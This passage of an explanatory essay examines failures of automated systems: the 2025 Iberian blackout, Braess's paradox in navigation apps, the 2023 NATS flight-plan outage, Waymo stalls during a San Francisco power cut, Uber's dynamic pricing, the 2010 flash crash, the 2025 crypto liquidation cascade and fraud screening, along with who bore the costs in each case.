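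The panel found that some generators were set to trip at voltages below the required limits, and that some units tripped instantly, with no delay to let a spike pass. Others measured the voltage at a point away from their connection to the grid, where it could be higher. Digital Substation reports that at least ten trips did not comply with the requirements.

The Granada transformer tripped when the voltage on its 400 kV side was 417.9 kV, within even the stricter European range. This does not prove that the relay was set wrongly. Many renewable plants in Spain share a collector substation, which gathers their power at a lower voltage, usually 220 kV, and passes it to the transmission grid. EPRI explains that during the cascade, fast changes on the 400 kV side caused overvoltage on the 220 kV side, and relays there responded. The panel criticised the design of voltage control in some of these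 local networks, as well as the protection settings. An owner could follow the manual for each device and still have a substation that disconnects while the main grid's voltage is within its normal range.

Near Badajoz, the last readings before the trip were 434.0 kV where the plants connected and about 430 kV on the substation's main conductors. These are also below 435 kV, but voltage was rising quickly, and the last reading from a control system may be slightly out of date. The evidence for the third group is weaker still. T&D World's *The Iberian Outage* reports that overvoltage protection caused some of those trips, but that the panel could not establish the cause of most. Investigators had trouble getting good data from several Spanish generating companies and local network operators, so although they could show that early trips happened and made the cascade worse, they could not classify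 every lost megawatt as compliant or non-compliant.

In its own June 2025 account, Red Eléctrica had already recommended checking these overvoltage protection settings in the networks that connect generators, to prevent incorrect disconnections (Red Eléctrica, 2025). Explaining the event by incorrect disconnections also put less of the blame on Red Eléctrica, which has said that it "did not fail". The panel assigned no liability, and who should pay remains in dispute.

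### What could have stopped it

The panel's simulations suggest that larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade. More inertia, the resistance to changes in frequency that heavy spinning generators provide, would not have kept Spain and Portugal in step with the rest of Europe. This weakens the popular argument that the blackout happened because solar panels lack spinning mass. The rules for renewable plants did matter, because under them plants that could have helped to control the voltage instead absorbed less reactive power as their output fell. The grid seems to have depended on plants that were few or underperforming, while the rules kept much of the available equipment from helping.

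The blackout involved both malfunction and drift. A relay with a threshold below the legal limit is a fault that its owner can correct. Plants that followed the fixed power factor, however, were doing what Spanish rules required. Such a rule does little harm while renewables are a small part of the supply and conventional plants control the voltage. By April 2025, it no longer suited the grid, because wind and solar were supplying much of Spain's power at midday and few conventional plants were running. ENTSO-E's report notes more generally that technical rules may become outdated in an industry that changes this quickly.

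Most of the proposed fixes involve more automation. The panel wants generators to respond automatically to voltage wherever possible, and grid operators to switch shunt reactors automatically, because staff could not do so in time. It also wants grid operators to check protection settings and investigate unexpected trips on ordinary days, before the same weakness contributes to a larger failure. In this case, people could have helped more in the months before the blackout, when they had time to notice that a setting was no longer suitable. Spain had warnings in that period, as EPRI describes repeated overvoltage and frequent disconnections in its system, and the panel found similar causes behind a 2024 incident in south-east Europe.

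The recommendations are voluntary, and the panel has no mandate to check whether anyone follows them. Red Eléctrica says Spain has implemented or is implementing many of them.

### When the household is part of the system

Some of the equipment that tripped on 28 April belonged to households. Data from two inverter manufacturers showed that rooftop solar systems disconnected as the voltage on the transmission grid rose. Neither the grid operators nor the local networks could see or control most of these systems. The owners had not sold anyone the right to switch off their systems, and few probably knew that an inverter had a voltage threshold. The panel recommended new technical requirements for small systems to stay connected during brief periods of high voltage. This may help prevent another cascade, but it does not help families who spent the night of the 28th without power.

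In August 2022, during hot weather in Colorado, thousands of Xcel Energy customers found that they could not change the temperature on their thermostats. They had joined a voluntary programme that let the utility adjust their air conditioning when demand was high, in return for bill credits. Customers could normally override an adjustment, but the programme made an exception for emergencies, and Xcel used it. The terms allowed this, although many customers had evidently expected to keep final control over the temperature in their homes.

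Xcel defended the event by pointing out that participation was voluntary and customers had received credits. Customers who disliked the result could leave the programme to avoid future events, but leaving gave them no redress for what had already happened. A customer with a medical need for cooling would have wanted an override that worked during the emergency.

Griddy, an electricity retailer in Texas, charged its customers a monthly fee and sold them power at the wholesale price, which was often cheaper than a fixed tariff. In February 2021, a winter storm disabled power plants across the state, and the wholesale price stayed at or near its cap of US$9,000 per megawatt-hour for days. At that price, a home that uses 50 kilowatt-hours in a day owes US$450 for that day. Some customers received bills for thousands of dollars.

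Griddy's customers had agreed to pay the wholesale price, and the billing software calculated it correctly. Griddy had urged them to switch to another retailer before the worst of the storm, but many could not find one that would take them in time. Unlike Xcel's customers, who had handed over control of a device, Griddy's customers still controlled every switch in the house, but in freezing weather they could not safely turn off enough to avoid the price.

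Customers got relief from public authorities rather than through their contracts. ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, removed Griddy from the market after it failed to pay what it owed, and moved its customers to other retailers. The state's attorney general sued the company for deceptive practices. Griddy filed for bankruptcy, and the resulting settlement released customers from their unpaid storm bills. People who had already paid were worse off than those who had not, because cancelling a debt is much simpler than recovering money from a bankrupt company. Later in 2021, Texas banned retailers from selling such plans to households.

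## How do machines run transport?

A grid operator balances supply and demand across a whole network, but nobody does the equivalent for a city's roads. Drivers, taxi companies and delivery firms each use their own software, and traffic is the combined effect of all of it. Aviation is more like the grid, because one organisation manages a country's airspace and can limit how many planes enter it.

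Transport software also has a wider mix of objectives. A navigation app searches for the fastest route for its user. A flight-plan processing system is meant to give air traffic controllers accurate data and keep corrupt data away from them. A driverless taxi is designed to finish its trip safely and legally. A ride-hailing platform selects which driver to offer a trip to and sets the fare and the driver's pay, presumably taking the company's income into account. Flight-plan processing follows fixed rules, while the other three rely to varying degrees on learned models, for example to predict a traffic jam or recognise a pedestrian.

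### The fastest route for each driver

A navigation app estimates the current speed on each stretch of road, largely from the phones of people driving there, and a solver finds the fastest route. Drivers who follow the advice change the traffic, and their phones then report the change. The Australian battery fleets and the spot price form the same kind of loop.

Every recommendation can be correct while the overall result is bad. In 1968, the German mathematician Dietrich Braess showed that a new road can make every journey slower, even though each driver picks the fastest route available. Traffic researchers call this Braess's paradox.

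In a common example, 4,000 drivers make the same trip each morning and can choose between two routes. Each route has one wide road, which always takes 45 minutes, and one narrow road, which takes x/100 minutes when x cars use it. The narrow road comes first on the northern route and last on the southern route.

If half the drivers take each route, each narrow road carries 2,000 cars and takes 20 minutes. The whole trip takes 20 + 45 = 65 minutes. Nobody can save time by switching, because one more car would make the other route slightly slower.

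The city now opens a link from the end of the northern narrow road to the start of the southern one. To keep the arithmetic simple, driving along the link takes no time. A driver can now use both narrow roads and avoid both wide ones, and the first person to try this needs only 20 + 20 = 40 minutes. Other drivers follow. Suppose that s of them use the link and the rest still split evenly between the old routes. Each narrow road then carries 2,000 + s/2 cars, which gives these times:

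- With the link: 2 × (2,000 + s/2)/100 = 40 + s/100 minutes
- By either old route: (2,000 + s/2)/100 + 45 = 65 + s/200 minutes

The link is faster as long as s is below 5,000. There are only 4,000 drivers, so all of them use it. Both narrow roads now take 40 minutes, so each trip takes 80 minutes instead of 65. Going back to an old route would take a driver 40 + 45 = 85 minutes, so nobody does.

The link could have shortened the average trip slightly, to about 64.7 minutes, if only 500 people had used it. But those 500 would have arrived after 45 minutes and everyone else after 67.5, so an app would have had to send most of its users on the slower route, and few people would keep such an app. Once more than 1,000 drivers use the link, the average trip takes longer than it did before the link opened.

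Drivers could reach the same bad result by trial and error, without phones. An app speeds this up by showing the shortcut to all its users, including those who would never have found it.

The example proves that this can happen, but its numbers were chosen to produce the paradox, so it can't show how much navigation apps slow down real traffic. The apps might also speed traffic up, because steering some drivers around a jam helps those still in it. To measure the net effect, researchers would need to know how people would have driven without the apps, which is difficult now that so many drivers use one.

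Total travel time would also leave out part of the harm. If an app sends a queue of cars down a residential street, the people who live there get the noise and danger, even if the drivers save time. Like the neighbour without a battery, they bear the effects of software they may not use.

### One flight plan, two shutdowns

Before an airliner crosses controlled airspace, the airline files a flight plan that lists the waypoints, or named locations, along its route. In the UK, NATS (En Route) Plc, or NERL, provides air traffic control for planes en route. Its software reads each plan, works out which part of the route lies in UK airspace and passes that part to the controllers. It typically processes about 800 plans in a busy hour.

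On 28 August 2023, a public holiday, a single valid flight plan stopped NATS's flight planning software for hours. The plan was for a French Bee flight from Los Angeles to Paris Orly, according to The Independent. An expert panel explained the failure in the *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024), commissioned by the UK's aviation regulator, the Civil Aviation Authority (CAA).

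The plan first went to Eurocontrol, which distributes flight plans in Europe. Eurocontrol's system converted the plan to a standard format and added waypoints, as it routinely does. NERL's software then identified the point where the plane would enter UK airspace and searched for the point where it would leave. It rejected the first two candidates, which Eurocontrol had added, because they were not in the airline's original plan.

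The third candidate was Deauville in northern France, code DVL. The original plan did contain a DVL, but that was Devils Lake in North Dakota, which the plane would pass long before it reached Britain. The software treated the two places as the same and concluded that the plane would leave UK airspace before entering it.

It detected that this was impossible and disconnected itself from the controllers' system, as its designers had intended it to do when data appeared corrupt. The backup took over, received the same plan and disconnected itself for the same reason. Both systems were down about 20 seconds after the plan arrived.

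The backup had its own power supply and stood in a separate room, but it ran the same software, so it protected against a broken computer but not against a software fault. NERL uses different software in the backups for its most safety-critical systems, such as radar and radio. It considered the cost of developing and testing a second program for flight plans a major obstacle.

NERL's staff could still enter flight plans by hand, but only about 60 an hour. The controllers' system held four hours of flight data, which became less accurate as planes changed their speed or route, so staff concentrated on updating the data for planes already in the air. NERL had to restrict traffic to 360 flights an hour at first, and to 30 by 1 pm. Nobody reported a safety incident caused directly by the failure.

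NERL estimated that doing the software's work manually at 80% of the automated capacity in the busy months would take about 200 more staff, cost £10.75 million a year and produce more errors. The panel agreed that keeping these extra staff was not justified. Once an automated system handles this much work, a manual fallback can maintain safety but not normal service.

Finding the fault took much longer than fixing it. The plan stayed at the front of a queue, so every time engineers reconnected the software, it received the plan again and stopped again. The engineer who could carry out a full restart was on call at home and needed an hour and a half to arrive. NERL asked the manufacturer, Frequentis Comsoft, for help more than four hours after the failure began. By its own estimate, the manufacturer took no more than 30 minutes to find the solution, which was to move the plan into a different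 queue.

The confusion between the two DVLs was an ordinary malfunction. More than 3,000 waypoints worldwide share a code with another, and NERL's design document had required the software to handle duplicates. The manufacturer missed this requirement when writing the code, and testing did not catch the omission. The software had processed over 15 million flight plans before this combination of circumstances arose.

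Stopping everything because of one plan is more debatable. NERL argued this was the safest response, because the software could not determine whether one plan was corrupt or many. The panel thought the system should have been able to set the plan aside. I find this more convincing, since every hour of a shutdown harms passengers and the controllers need protection only from the bad plan.

NERL's financial incentives took little account of those passengers. The CAA can penalise the company for minutes of delay, but this measure leaves out cancelled flights, so it is a poor proxy for service on a day of mass cancellations, though a reasonable one on ordinary days. NERL expected a penalty of about £1.8 million for 2023, while the panel put the total cost of the failure at £75 million to £100 million.

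### Care without compensation

The CAA estimates that the failure affected over 700,000 passengers. About 300,000 of them had their flights cancelled, around 95,000 had delays of more than three hours, and at least 300,000 had shorter delays. NERL lifted the last restrictions at 6:03 pm, but by then planes and crews were in the wrong places, and some passengers didn't get home until the following weekend.

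Under a UK law called Regulation 261, an airline owes passengers care whatever caused the disruption. Care includes another flight and, where appropriate, meals and a hotel. Compensation is a separate fixed sum of £110 to £520, depending on the distance and the delay, and the airline does not have to pay it when "extraordinary circumstances" outside its control caused the problem. The CAA said early on that the failure was likely to count as extraordinary circumstances, so passengers could generally claim care but no fixed compensation.

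This is fair to the airlines, which did not cause the failure and still spent about £65 million on it. It is harder on the passengers, who were not at fault either. Some lost several days' wages or a holiday they had paid for, which care does not cover. They were not NERL's customers, so they had no obvious place to complain about the company whose system had failed.

On British railways, by contrast, train companies compensate passengers for delays whatever the cause, and Network Rail, which runs the tracks, reimburses the companies when it is at fault. The panel considered this model for aviation and decided against it. It thought airlines should not pay for other people's mistakes, and NERL's potential bill could be out of proportion to its revenue, which might raise fares.

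NERL had also argued that liability could discourage it from restricting flights when safety required doing so. The panel disagreed because it considered safety firmly protected by law and by the company's culture. It recommended stronger financial incentives for NERL instead of direct liability.

Many passengers had trouble getting even the care they were entitled to. At least one airline handed out leaflets telling people to make their own way home and claim the money back later. A woman stranded abroad with her child spent £900 on accommodation, taxis, food and clothing, and was offered only the price of her original flight. A couple promised a refund within seven days were still waiting five months later. Some airlines told passengers they were owed nothing because the incident was outside the airline's control, but airlines can refuse only the fixed compensation for that reason and must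 still provide care such as a hotel.

The panel could not establish how common these cases were, because the major airlines declined to help it survey affected passengers. It had to rely on interviews with 42 people and some individual reports, which show what went wrong in particular cases.

### When hundreds of taxis need help

Like NERL's software, a driverless taxi can respond to uncertainty by stopping. This may be sensible for one car on a quiet street, but it causes problems when many cars stop at once during an emergency.

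On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the local utility's customers there, according to Fortune (2025). Traffic lights went dark, and cars operated by Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, stopped at junctions with their hazard lights flashing, some of them in the middle of the junction.

Waymo published its explanation three days later in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, as human drivers are supposed to, but sometimes send a remote employee a request to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, and they sent so many requests at about the same time that a backlog built up. Some cars waited in the road for an answer.

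The Voice of San Francisco reports from a later city hearing that the cars coped fairly well at first, and that requests increased towards the evening. A commentary at Stanford's Center for Internet and Society points out that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have to move particular cars first. A system that treats each car separately would not be good at working out that order.

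At 4 pm, Waymo told the San Francisco Chronicle that its service was still running. At 5:46 pm, the city's mayor, Daniel Lurie, texted Waymo's chief executive that one of its cars was blocking a fire engine on its way to a fire. Waymo paused the service at 6 pm, according to the Chronicle's account, republished by the trade magazine Mass Transit (2026). KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that city dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for emergency services and once waited 53 minutes.

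It is unclear how many cars stalled. Local News Matters reports over 1,500, which seems high because Waymo had only about 2,500 cars across five metropolitan areas. Waymo gave no number when California's Public Utilities Commission asked about the incident in January, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). A Waymo representative acknowledged a "small number of instances" in which stalled cars obstructed emergency vehicles.

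Waymo's explanation also leaves open how much connection problems contributed. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut disabled cellular networks as well as traffic lights, but Waymo's post does not mention the network failure. A car with a weak connection might wait a long time for an answer even if an employee is free to give one.

Waymo said the confirmation rule dated from the early days of its service and had worked in smaller outages, and that it was now adjusting the rule to its current scale. This is a fairly clear case of drift, since the rule stayed the same while the fleet grew until one power cut could produce more questions than the staff could answer. Philip Koopman, an expert on autonomous vehicles at Carnegie Mellon University, described the incident to Fortune as a failure of operational management, not of the cars' software.

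Waymo's main remedy is to have its cars ask remote staff for help less often. In a large outage, it can now send an instruction to the whole fleet so that cars don't need to contact staff at junctions where the traffic lights are out, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026). This should shorten the queue of requests, but it depends on the instruction reaching the cars, and it removes a human check in conditions that the company once considered uncertain enough to need one.

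Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, told Reuters that the federal government should instead regulate remote operations and make companies keep backup capacity for catastrophic failures (Cyprus Mail, 2026). This would preserve the human check, but the extra staff would have little to do on most days, the same problem NERL's reserve of typists would have had.

California's two regulators of driverless taxis said they were looking into the incident. One of them, the Department of Motor Vehicles, was already drafting standards for remote drivers. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority reported that Waymo apologised at the city hearing and agreed with officials that firefighters and police were having to move its cars too often.

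Waymo cars were involved in more gridlock on the Fourth of July, after the company had announced its fixes, although the cause may have been different. Lurie then asked the state for stricter rules during emergencies and major events (ABC7 San Francisco, *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown*, 2026). Federal standards proposed later that month would, "on paper", keep robotaxis out of the way of emergency services, according to Pho (2026) in *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos*.

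### Who gets the fare

Uber's pricing program makes decisions about individual people on every trip. In the UK, the company used to calculate fares from time and distance and keep a fixed share, at first 20% and later 25%, so when a passenger paid more, the driver earned proportionally more.

In early 2023, Uber began introducing dynamic pricing, starting in London. The program now sets the passenger's fare and the driver's pay separately, based on the location, the time, the probability that either side will cancel, and other factors that Uber does not disclose. Drivers see their own pay before they accept a trip, but not the passenger's fare, and Uber bars them from asking passengers about it.

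Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025) got around this in *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* by using data protection law, which entitles people to a copy of the data a company holds about them. The Oxford-led team worked with Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that represents gig workers and requests such data on their behalf. 258 drivers contributed records of over 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024. The records included passenger fares but no trip numbers, so the researchers matched fares to payments by their timestamps.

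The main results were:

| | Before dynamic pricing | After |
|---|---|---|
| Uber's cut, mean | 25% | 25% |
| Uber's cut, median | 25% | 29% |
| Driver's hourly pay, counting waiting time | £22.20 | £19.06 |
| Driver's hourly pay, without waiting time | £37.01 | £35.91 |
| Uber's income per hour on a trip, after paying the driver | £8.47 | £11.70 |

The pay figures compare the year before the change with the year after, and adjust for inflation but not for drivers' costs, such as fuel and insurance. Uber pays drivers on the way to a passenger and during the trip, but UK courts have ruled that time spent waiting for an offer also counts as work. When waiting time is included, pay fell by 14%. In most months since 2023, drivers have spent more time waiting than driving passengers.

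Uber's income per hour can rise even if its mean cut stays at 25%, because it takes a larger share of expensive trips. Suppose it takes 10% of a £10 fare and 40% of a £40 fare. The mean cut is 25%, but Uber keeps £17 out of £50, or 34%. The researchers found that Uber's hourly income rose by 38%. The increase is probably somewhat smaller in real terms, because the earlier figure covers January 2020 to February 2022 and they do not appear to have adjusted for inflation.

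Uber told the BBC that it did "not recognise the figures" and that some of the claims were "totally false". It said that drivers see their potential earnings before accepting a trip and get a weekly summary of how the money was divided, and that its average weekly share had been stable for several years. The study's mean of 25% supports this last point. But Uber could take a larger share of expensive fares while its average stayed stable, and its reply does not address that. The company also pointed out that UK drivers earned over £1 billion in the first quarter of 2025, but that total is a poor guide to hourly pay.

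The study used a small sample, 258 of about 100,000 Uber drivers in the UK. They volunteered through an organisation that campaigns for drivers, so those with grievances may be overrepresented. More drivers may have joined Uber, or demand may have fallen, at around the same time, and the authors acknowledge that they cannot isolate the effect of dynamic pricing on pay or waiting time. The findings about how Uber divides each fare are more reliable because the division comes directly from the pricing program.

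Average hourly pay also fell after the change among the 114 drivers who worked throughout both years, from £18.52 to £17.07, or 8%. Of these drivers, 93 earned less per hour and 21 earned more. The paper calls the 8% drop larger than the one across all drivers, but its own figures show it was smaller.

The claim that pay has become unpredictable is less convincing. The researchers trained models on trips from one year and tested how well they predicted pay in another. A score of 1 is perfect, and a score below 0 is worse than guessing the average. Models trained on 2022 trips scored −54 on 2023, but models trained on 2019 trips scored 0.83 on 2024, so the old patterns had not disappeared. Something unusual about the 2022 records may partly explain the −54. Models trained on 2023 trips also did well on 2024, which suggests that experienced drivers could learn the new patterns in time.

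*FairFare* (2025), a US project that also collects drivers' records, found that Uber and similar companies took 30% of what customers paid across 76,625 rides by 45 drivers. The sample is even smaller than the British one, and the US market has different rules, so the similar percentage only weakly supports the British result.

Drivers have few ways to act on this. One driver said he complained to Uber about the gap between the fare and his pay, and the company replied that he had seen the price upfront and accepted it. Since around the start of 2025, the app has shown each driver Uber's average cut for the week, but not its cut of any particular trip, so drivers have little to base a challenge on. They can turn down badly paid trips, but some suspected that the program then offers them less work. The study can't confirm this, although drivers whose pay had held up tended to accept slightly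 more of the trips they were offered.

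## How do machines run financial markets and payments?

Prices on a stock exchange come from the orders that traders send, and programs now write many of those orders. No single company sets the price, whereas Uber sets both the fare and the driver's pay.

An exchange runs software called a matching engine, which keeps a list of offers to buy and sell, called the order book, and pairs each new order with the best offer on the other side. Trading programs read the resulting prices and send more orders. When customers trade with borrowed money, liquidation software checks their collateral against current prices and sells their holdings if the collateral runs low. Banks' fraud-screening software blocks or releases payments between the accounts involved.

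These programs can trigger one another and harm a customer even when each one follows its rules. Suppose a large sale uses up the best offers to buy and the price drops. Some trading programs then withdraw their own offers, so the next seller gets a worse price. That price triggers forced sales from customers with little collateral. One of them tries to save her position by transferring more money to the exchange, but her bank's screening program holds the transfer because it is unusually large, and the exchange liquidates her position.

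Official figures for the automated share of trading are old. A study of 100 stocks in nine countries by ESMA, the EU's financial markets regulator, put high-frequency trading at 24% to 43% of the value traded in May 2013, depending on the method of counting (summarised by CMS in *ESMA*, 2014). In high-frequency trading, programs trade very fast and hold positions briefly. The figures exclude slower algorithmic trading, and the total has probably grown since. ESMA's (2026) guidance for national supervisors refers to the "extended use of artificial intelligence in algorithmic trading" and names pre-trade controls as an area where supervisors had diverged. These controls are meant to stop erroneous orders before a firm sends them (Regulation Tomorrow, *ESMA supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading*, 2026).

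The best-documented failure needed no AI, and the order that set it off was not an error in the usual sense.

### A program that ignored the price

On 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of US shares fell by nearly 1,000 points and recovered most of the loss the same afternoon. Staff at two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), reconstructed this "flash crash" in *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*. MarketWatch published an edited summary in *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010).

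Investors were already nervous that day about Greek government debt. The main trouble began in the E-Mini, a futures contract that follows the S&P 500 share index. By 2:30 pm, the standing offers to buy E-Minis had shrunk from nearly $6 billion in the morning to $2.65 billion. Two minutes later, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect its shareholdings against a fall.

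The company used a program that aimed to sell at 9% of the volume traded over the previous minute, regardless of price or time. At that rate, selling 75,000 contracts would take as long as the market took to trade about 830,000. The program sold the 75,000 in 20 minutes. In an earlier large sale, when the company combined manual trading with programs that took account of price and time, the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours.

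The program used trading volume as a proxy for how much selling the market could absorb. This works tolerably well when buyers intend to keep what they buy. But many of the first buyers that afternoon were probably high-frequency trading firms, which together rarely held more than three or four thousand contracts. They built up about 3,300, then sold about 2,000 of them in the four minutes from 2:41 pm. They also traded nearly 140,000 contracts during that time, and the sell program responded to the higher volume by selling faster. If such firms trade 10,000 contracts among themselves in one minute, a program with this rule sells 900 more in the next, even though no new investor has arrived.

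In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13, these firms traded over 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. Offers to buy fell to about $58 million, less than 1% of the morning's level, and the price dropped another 1.7%.

At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped E-Mini trading for five seconds. Selling pressure eased and buyers entered new orders. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then rose. CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, credits the pause with the recovery. The company has an interest in that conclusion, but the regulators' timeline supports it.

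The sell program kept running until about 2:51 pm. It sold about 35,000 contracts before the pause and the rest, more than half of the total, while prices were recovering. It is hard to blame the program alone, because the same rule did little visible damage once buyers returned.

*The Flash Crash*, a study based on the exchange's audit records, found that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash and traded much as they had on the previous three days. But their usual trading was not harmless, because it inflated the figure that determined how fast the sell program sold.

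### When the buyers switch off

The fall spread from futures to shares through arbitrageurs, traders who profit when prices that should move together diverge. They bought the cheap futures and sold the matching shares. Around 2:45 pm, the sudden drop automatically paused the trading systems of many firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell shares.

Staff at these firms then had to work out whether their price data were wrong, how much risk they could take and whether the exchanges might later cancel their trades. Some offered worse prices or smaller amounts, and a significant number withdrew. Each pause protected one firm, as a relay protects one solar plant, but left fewer buyers for everybody else. The five-second stop in futures trading worked better because it applied to every trader in that market at once.

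Many small investors had placed stop-loss orders, which trigger a sale when the price falls to a chosen level. In its basic form, the order then accepts whatever price is available, so setting the level at $36 on a $40 share doesn't guarantee a sale near $36, even if the owner thinks it does. With the usual buyers gone, some sales went through at "stub quotes", prices so far from the market that nobody expected to trade at them. Market-making firms had to quote prices to buy and sell at all times, and they could satisfy the rule by offering to buy at a cent or to sell at $100,000.

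Some trades went through at those prices. Between 2:40 and 3:00 pm, over 20,000 trades took place at least 60% away from the security's 2:40 price, many of them for retail customers. By about 3 pm, most prices had returned to normal.

The regulators responded with a rule that stops trading in a share across all US markets for five minutes if its price has moved 10% in the previous five minutes. The SEC also approved a ban on stub quotes in November 2010, according to Bloomberg Law's *Clearly Erroneous Trades, Circuit Breakers, and Related Developments*.

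### Just inside the line

After the market closed, the exchanges and FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulator, agreed to cancel every trade priced at least 60% above or below the reference price, usually the last price before the disruption. Bloomberg Law counts 20,761 cancelled trades in 326 securities.

The rules did not require such a high threshold. The guideline for an event involving five or more securities was 10%, though exchanges could choose a higher figure. The SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; BATS Exchange, Inc.; NASDAQ OMX BX, Inc* (2010), an order approving new cancellation rules, criticises the choice of 60% as unclear to market participants. One exchange, BATS, explained that the announcement was delayed because the exchanges needed time to settle on a percentage. The old rules gave no basis for 60% in particular, and it is hard to see why 50% or 70% would have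 been less suitable.

The table applies the thresholds to a share worth $40 before the crash. The last column shows the rule the SEC approved afterwards for events involving 20 or more securities, when the new trading pauses do not apply.

| Sale price | Distance from $40 | At the 10% guideline | At the 60% used on 6 May | At the later 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $35.00 | 12.5% | Cancelled | Stands | Stands |
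| $25.00 | 37.5% | Cancelled | Stands | Cancelled |
| $16.10 | 59.75% | Cancelled | Stands | Cancelled |
| $15.90 | 60.25% | Cancelled | Cancelled | Cancelled |

Somebody who sold 100 shares at $15.90 got them back, but somebody who sold 100 at $16.10 had to accept the sale and was $2,390 worse off than if they had kept the shares until the price recovered. The trade outlet FOW reports in *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* that many more trades at badly depressed prices stood. Over 98% of the roughly two billion shares traded in those 20 minutes changed hands within 10% of their earlier price, so a 10% threshold could have covered at most about 40 million shares.

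One argument for cancelling few trades is that cancellations can leave traders with losses. Suppose a trader bought a share at $15.90 and resold it minutes later for $30. If the exchange cancels the purchase but not the resale, the trader owes a share and has to buy it back at about $40. Traders who fear this have good reason to stay away during a crash, when sellers need them most. Several firms told the regulators that they had worried about this on 6 May.

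Four of the nine comments the SEC received on the new rules therefore recommended that exchanges correct the price and let the trade stand. This would have helped the seller at $16.10 without leaving the buyer short of a share. As a first step, the SEC approved the fixed thresholds of 10% for events involving five to 19 securities and 30% for larger events. One commenter warned that a trader could push an event into the higher band by causing an erroneous trade in one more stock.

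Fixed thresholds still treat investors with almost identical losses differently, but investors can at least know most of the thresholds in advance. The seller at $16.10 can in practice only seek recourse. Next time, she can add a minimum price to her stop-loss order, though her shares may then not sell at all.

### Forced sales on 10 October 2025

Crypto exchanges use liquidation software much more aggressively than most stockbrokers do. In a traditional margin call, a broker asks the customer for more collateral and may allow some time to provide it. A crypto exchange can close a customer's position within seconds, at any hour.

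A customer with $1,000 of collateral might take a $10,000 long position, which gains when Bitcoin rises. A 10% fall would use up all the collateral, so the exchange sells the position shortly before that point. The sale pushes the price down a little, which can trigger the sale of the next customer's position. In this cascade, even customers who expect the price to recover have to sell.

On Friday 10 October 2025, Donald Trump announced a 100% tariff on Chinese imports. According to CoinShares' *Billions in liquidations*, Bitcoin then fell 14.5%, from a high of about $122,600 to about $104,800, which was enough to wipe out a ten-times-leveraged position opened at the high. Smaller tokens fell further, and one, ATOM, briefly dropped from $4 to $0.001 on Binance, the largest crypto exchange.

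Brave New Coin's *Binance Announces Some User Compensation After $20 Billion Market Crash* (2025) reports that $19.3 billion in positions held by nearly 1.7 million traders was liquidated within 24 hours. Other industry outlets give similar totals, but they may be using the same data. The $19 billion is the size of the positions, not the amount people lost. In the example above, the full $10,000 position counts towards the total, but the customer loses at most $1,000.

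The speed of the cascade is less certain. CoinGecko reports that $3.21 billion disappeared in one minute and that about 70% of the liquidations, $6.93 billion, happened in 40 minutes. But $6.93 billion is about 36% of $19 billion, so the 70% and the $6.93 billion can't both refer to that total.

Technical failures at the exchanges prevented many customers from adding collateral, according to *Inside the $19B Flash Crash* by insights4vc. Some might otherwise have saved their positions. *Gone in 60 Seconds*, by the law firm Seward & Kissel, identifies another weakness, which is that the price that triggered liquidations came from a single source. An average across several exchanges might have produced a different outcome. Like trading volume in 2010, one exchange's price is a proxy that becomes unreliable in a panic, when the software relies on it most.

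### Taking from the winners

Short sellers, the traders who had bet on a fall, could lose out too. In a futures market, one side's losses pay for the other side's gains. If Bitcoin falls by 14.5%, a short seller with a $10,000 position has earned $1,450. The customer on the other side has put up only $1,000, so if the exchange cannot sell that customer's position in time, $450 of the short seller's gain is uncovered.

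The exchange first draws on an insurance fund. Insights4vc reports that Binance used about $188 million from its fund. If the fund can't cover the gap, or the exchange wants to preserve it, the software closes profitable positions early, a practice called auto-deleveraging. In the example, the short seller would get about $1,000 instead of $1,450 and earn nothing from any further fall.

Auto-deleveraging keeps the exchange solvent, and without it some winners might not get paid. It is worst for people who were not speculating. A company that owns Bitcoin might take a short position as insurance against a fall in the price. If the exchange closes that position while the price is falling, the company still owns the Bitcoin but has lost its protection against further falls.

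Binance acknowledged technical problems and paid affected users about $283 million. Two days later, it announced another $300 million for users who had suffered forced liquidations, and $100 million in low-interest loans for institutions, according to Bloomberg Government's *Binance Raises Compensation for Customers Liquidated in Selloff* (2025). Binance refused to cover losses from market movements or unrealised profits, DL News reports. A short seller who missed a further gain would presumably get nothing under these terms.

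Customers with other claims could contact customer service, and Binance would review each case itself. It therefore decided which losses its own systems had caused, though these are difficult to separate from losses caused by the general fall in prices. The head of a rival exchange, OKX, publicly blamed Binance's marketing for making the crash worse. Binance reported only about $2.4 billion of the liquidations, or an eighth of the total, and its payments did not help traders on other platforms.

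In 2010, several exchanges reversed trades that crossed a single threshold, which applied to everyone. Most of the 2025 trades stood, and redress depended on which company had handled them and how much it was willing to pay.

### Why a bank may not explain a frozen account

Payment screening makes decisions about named people. A typical system combines fixed rules, such as a limit on transfers to new recipients, with a machine-learning model that estimates how likely a payment is to be fraudulent. If that estimate exceeds a threshold, the system can hold the payment, block the account or pass the case to an analyst.

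Even an accurate fraud-detection system will stop many honest customers, because fraud is rare. Suppose 100 of every 100,000 payments are fraudulent, and the system catches 90 of them but also wrongly flags 1% of the honest payments, which is 999. About eleven of every twelve flagged payments are honest. Raising the threshold for flagging a payment would reduce these mistakes but let more fraud through. Real systems vary widely, but the same problem arises whenever a program searches for something rare.

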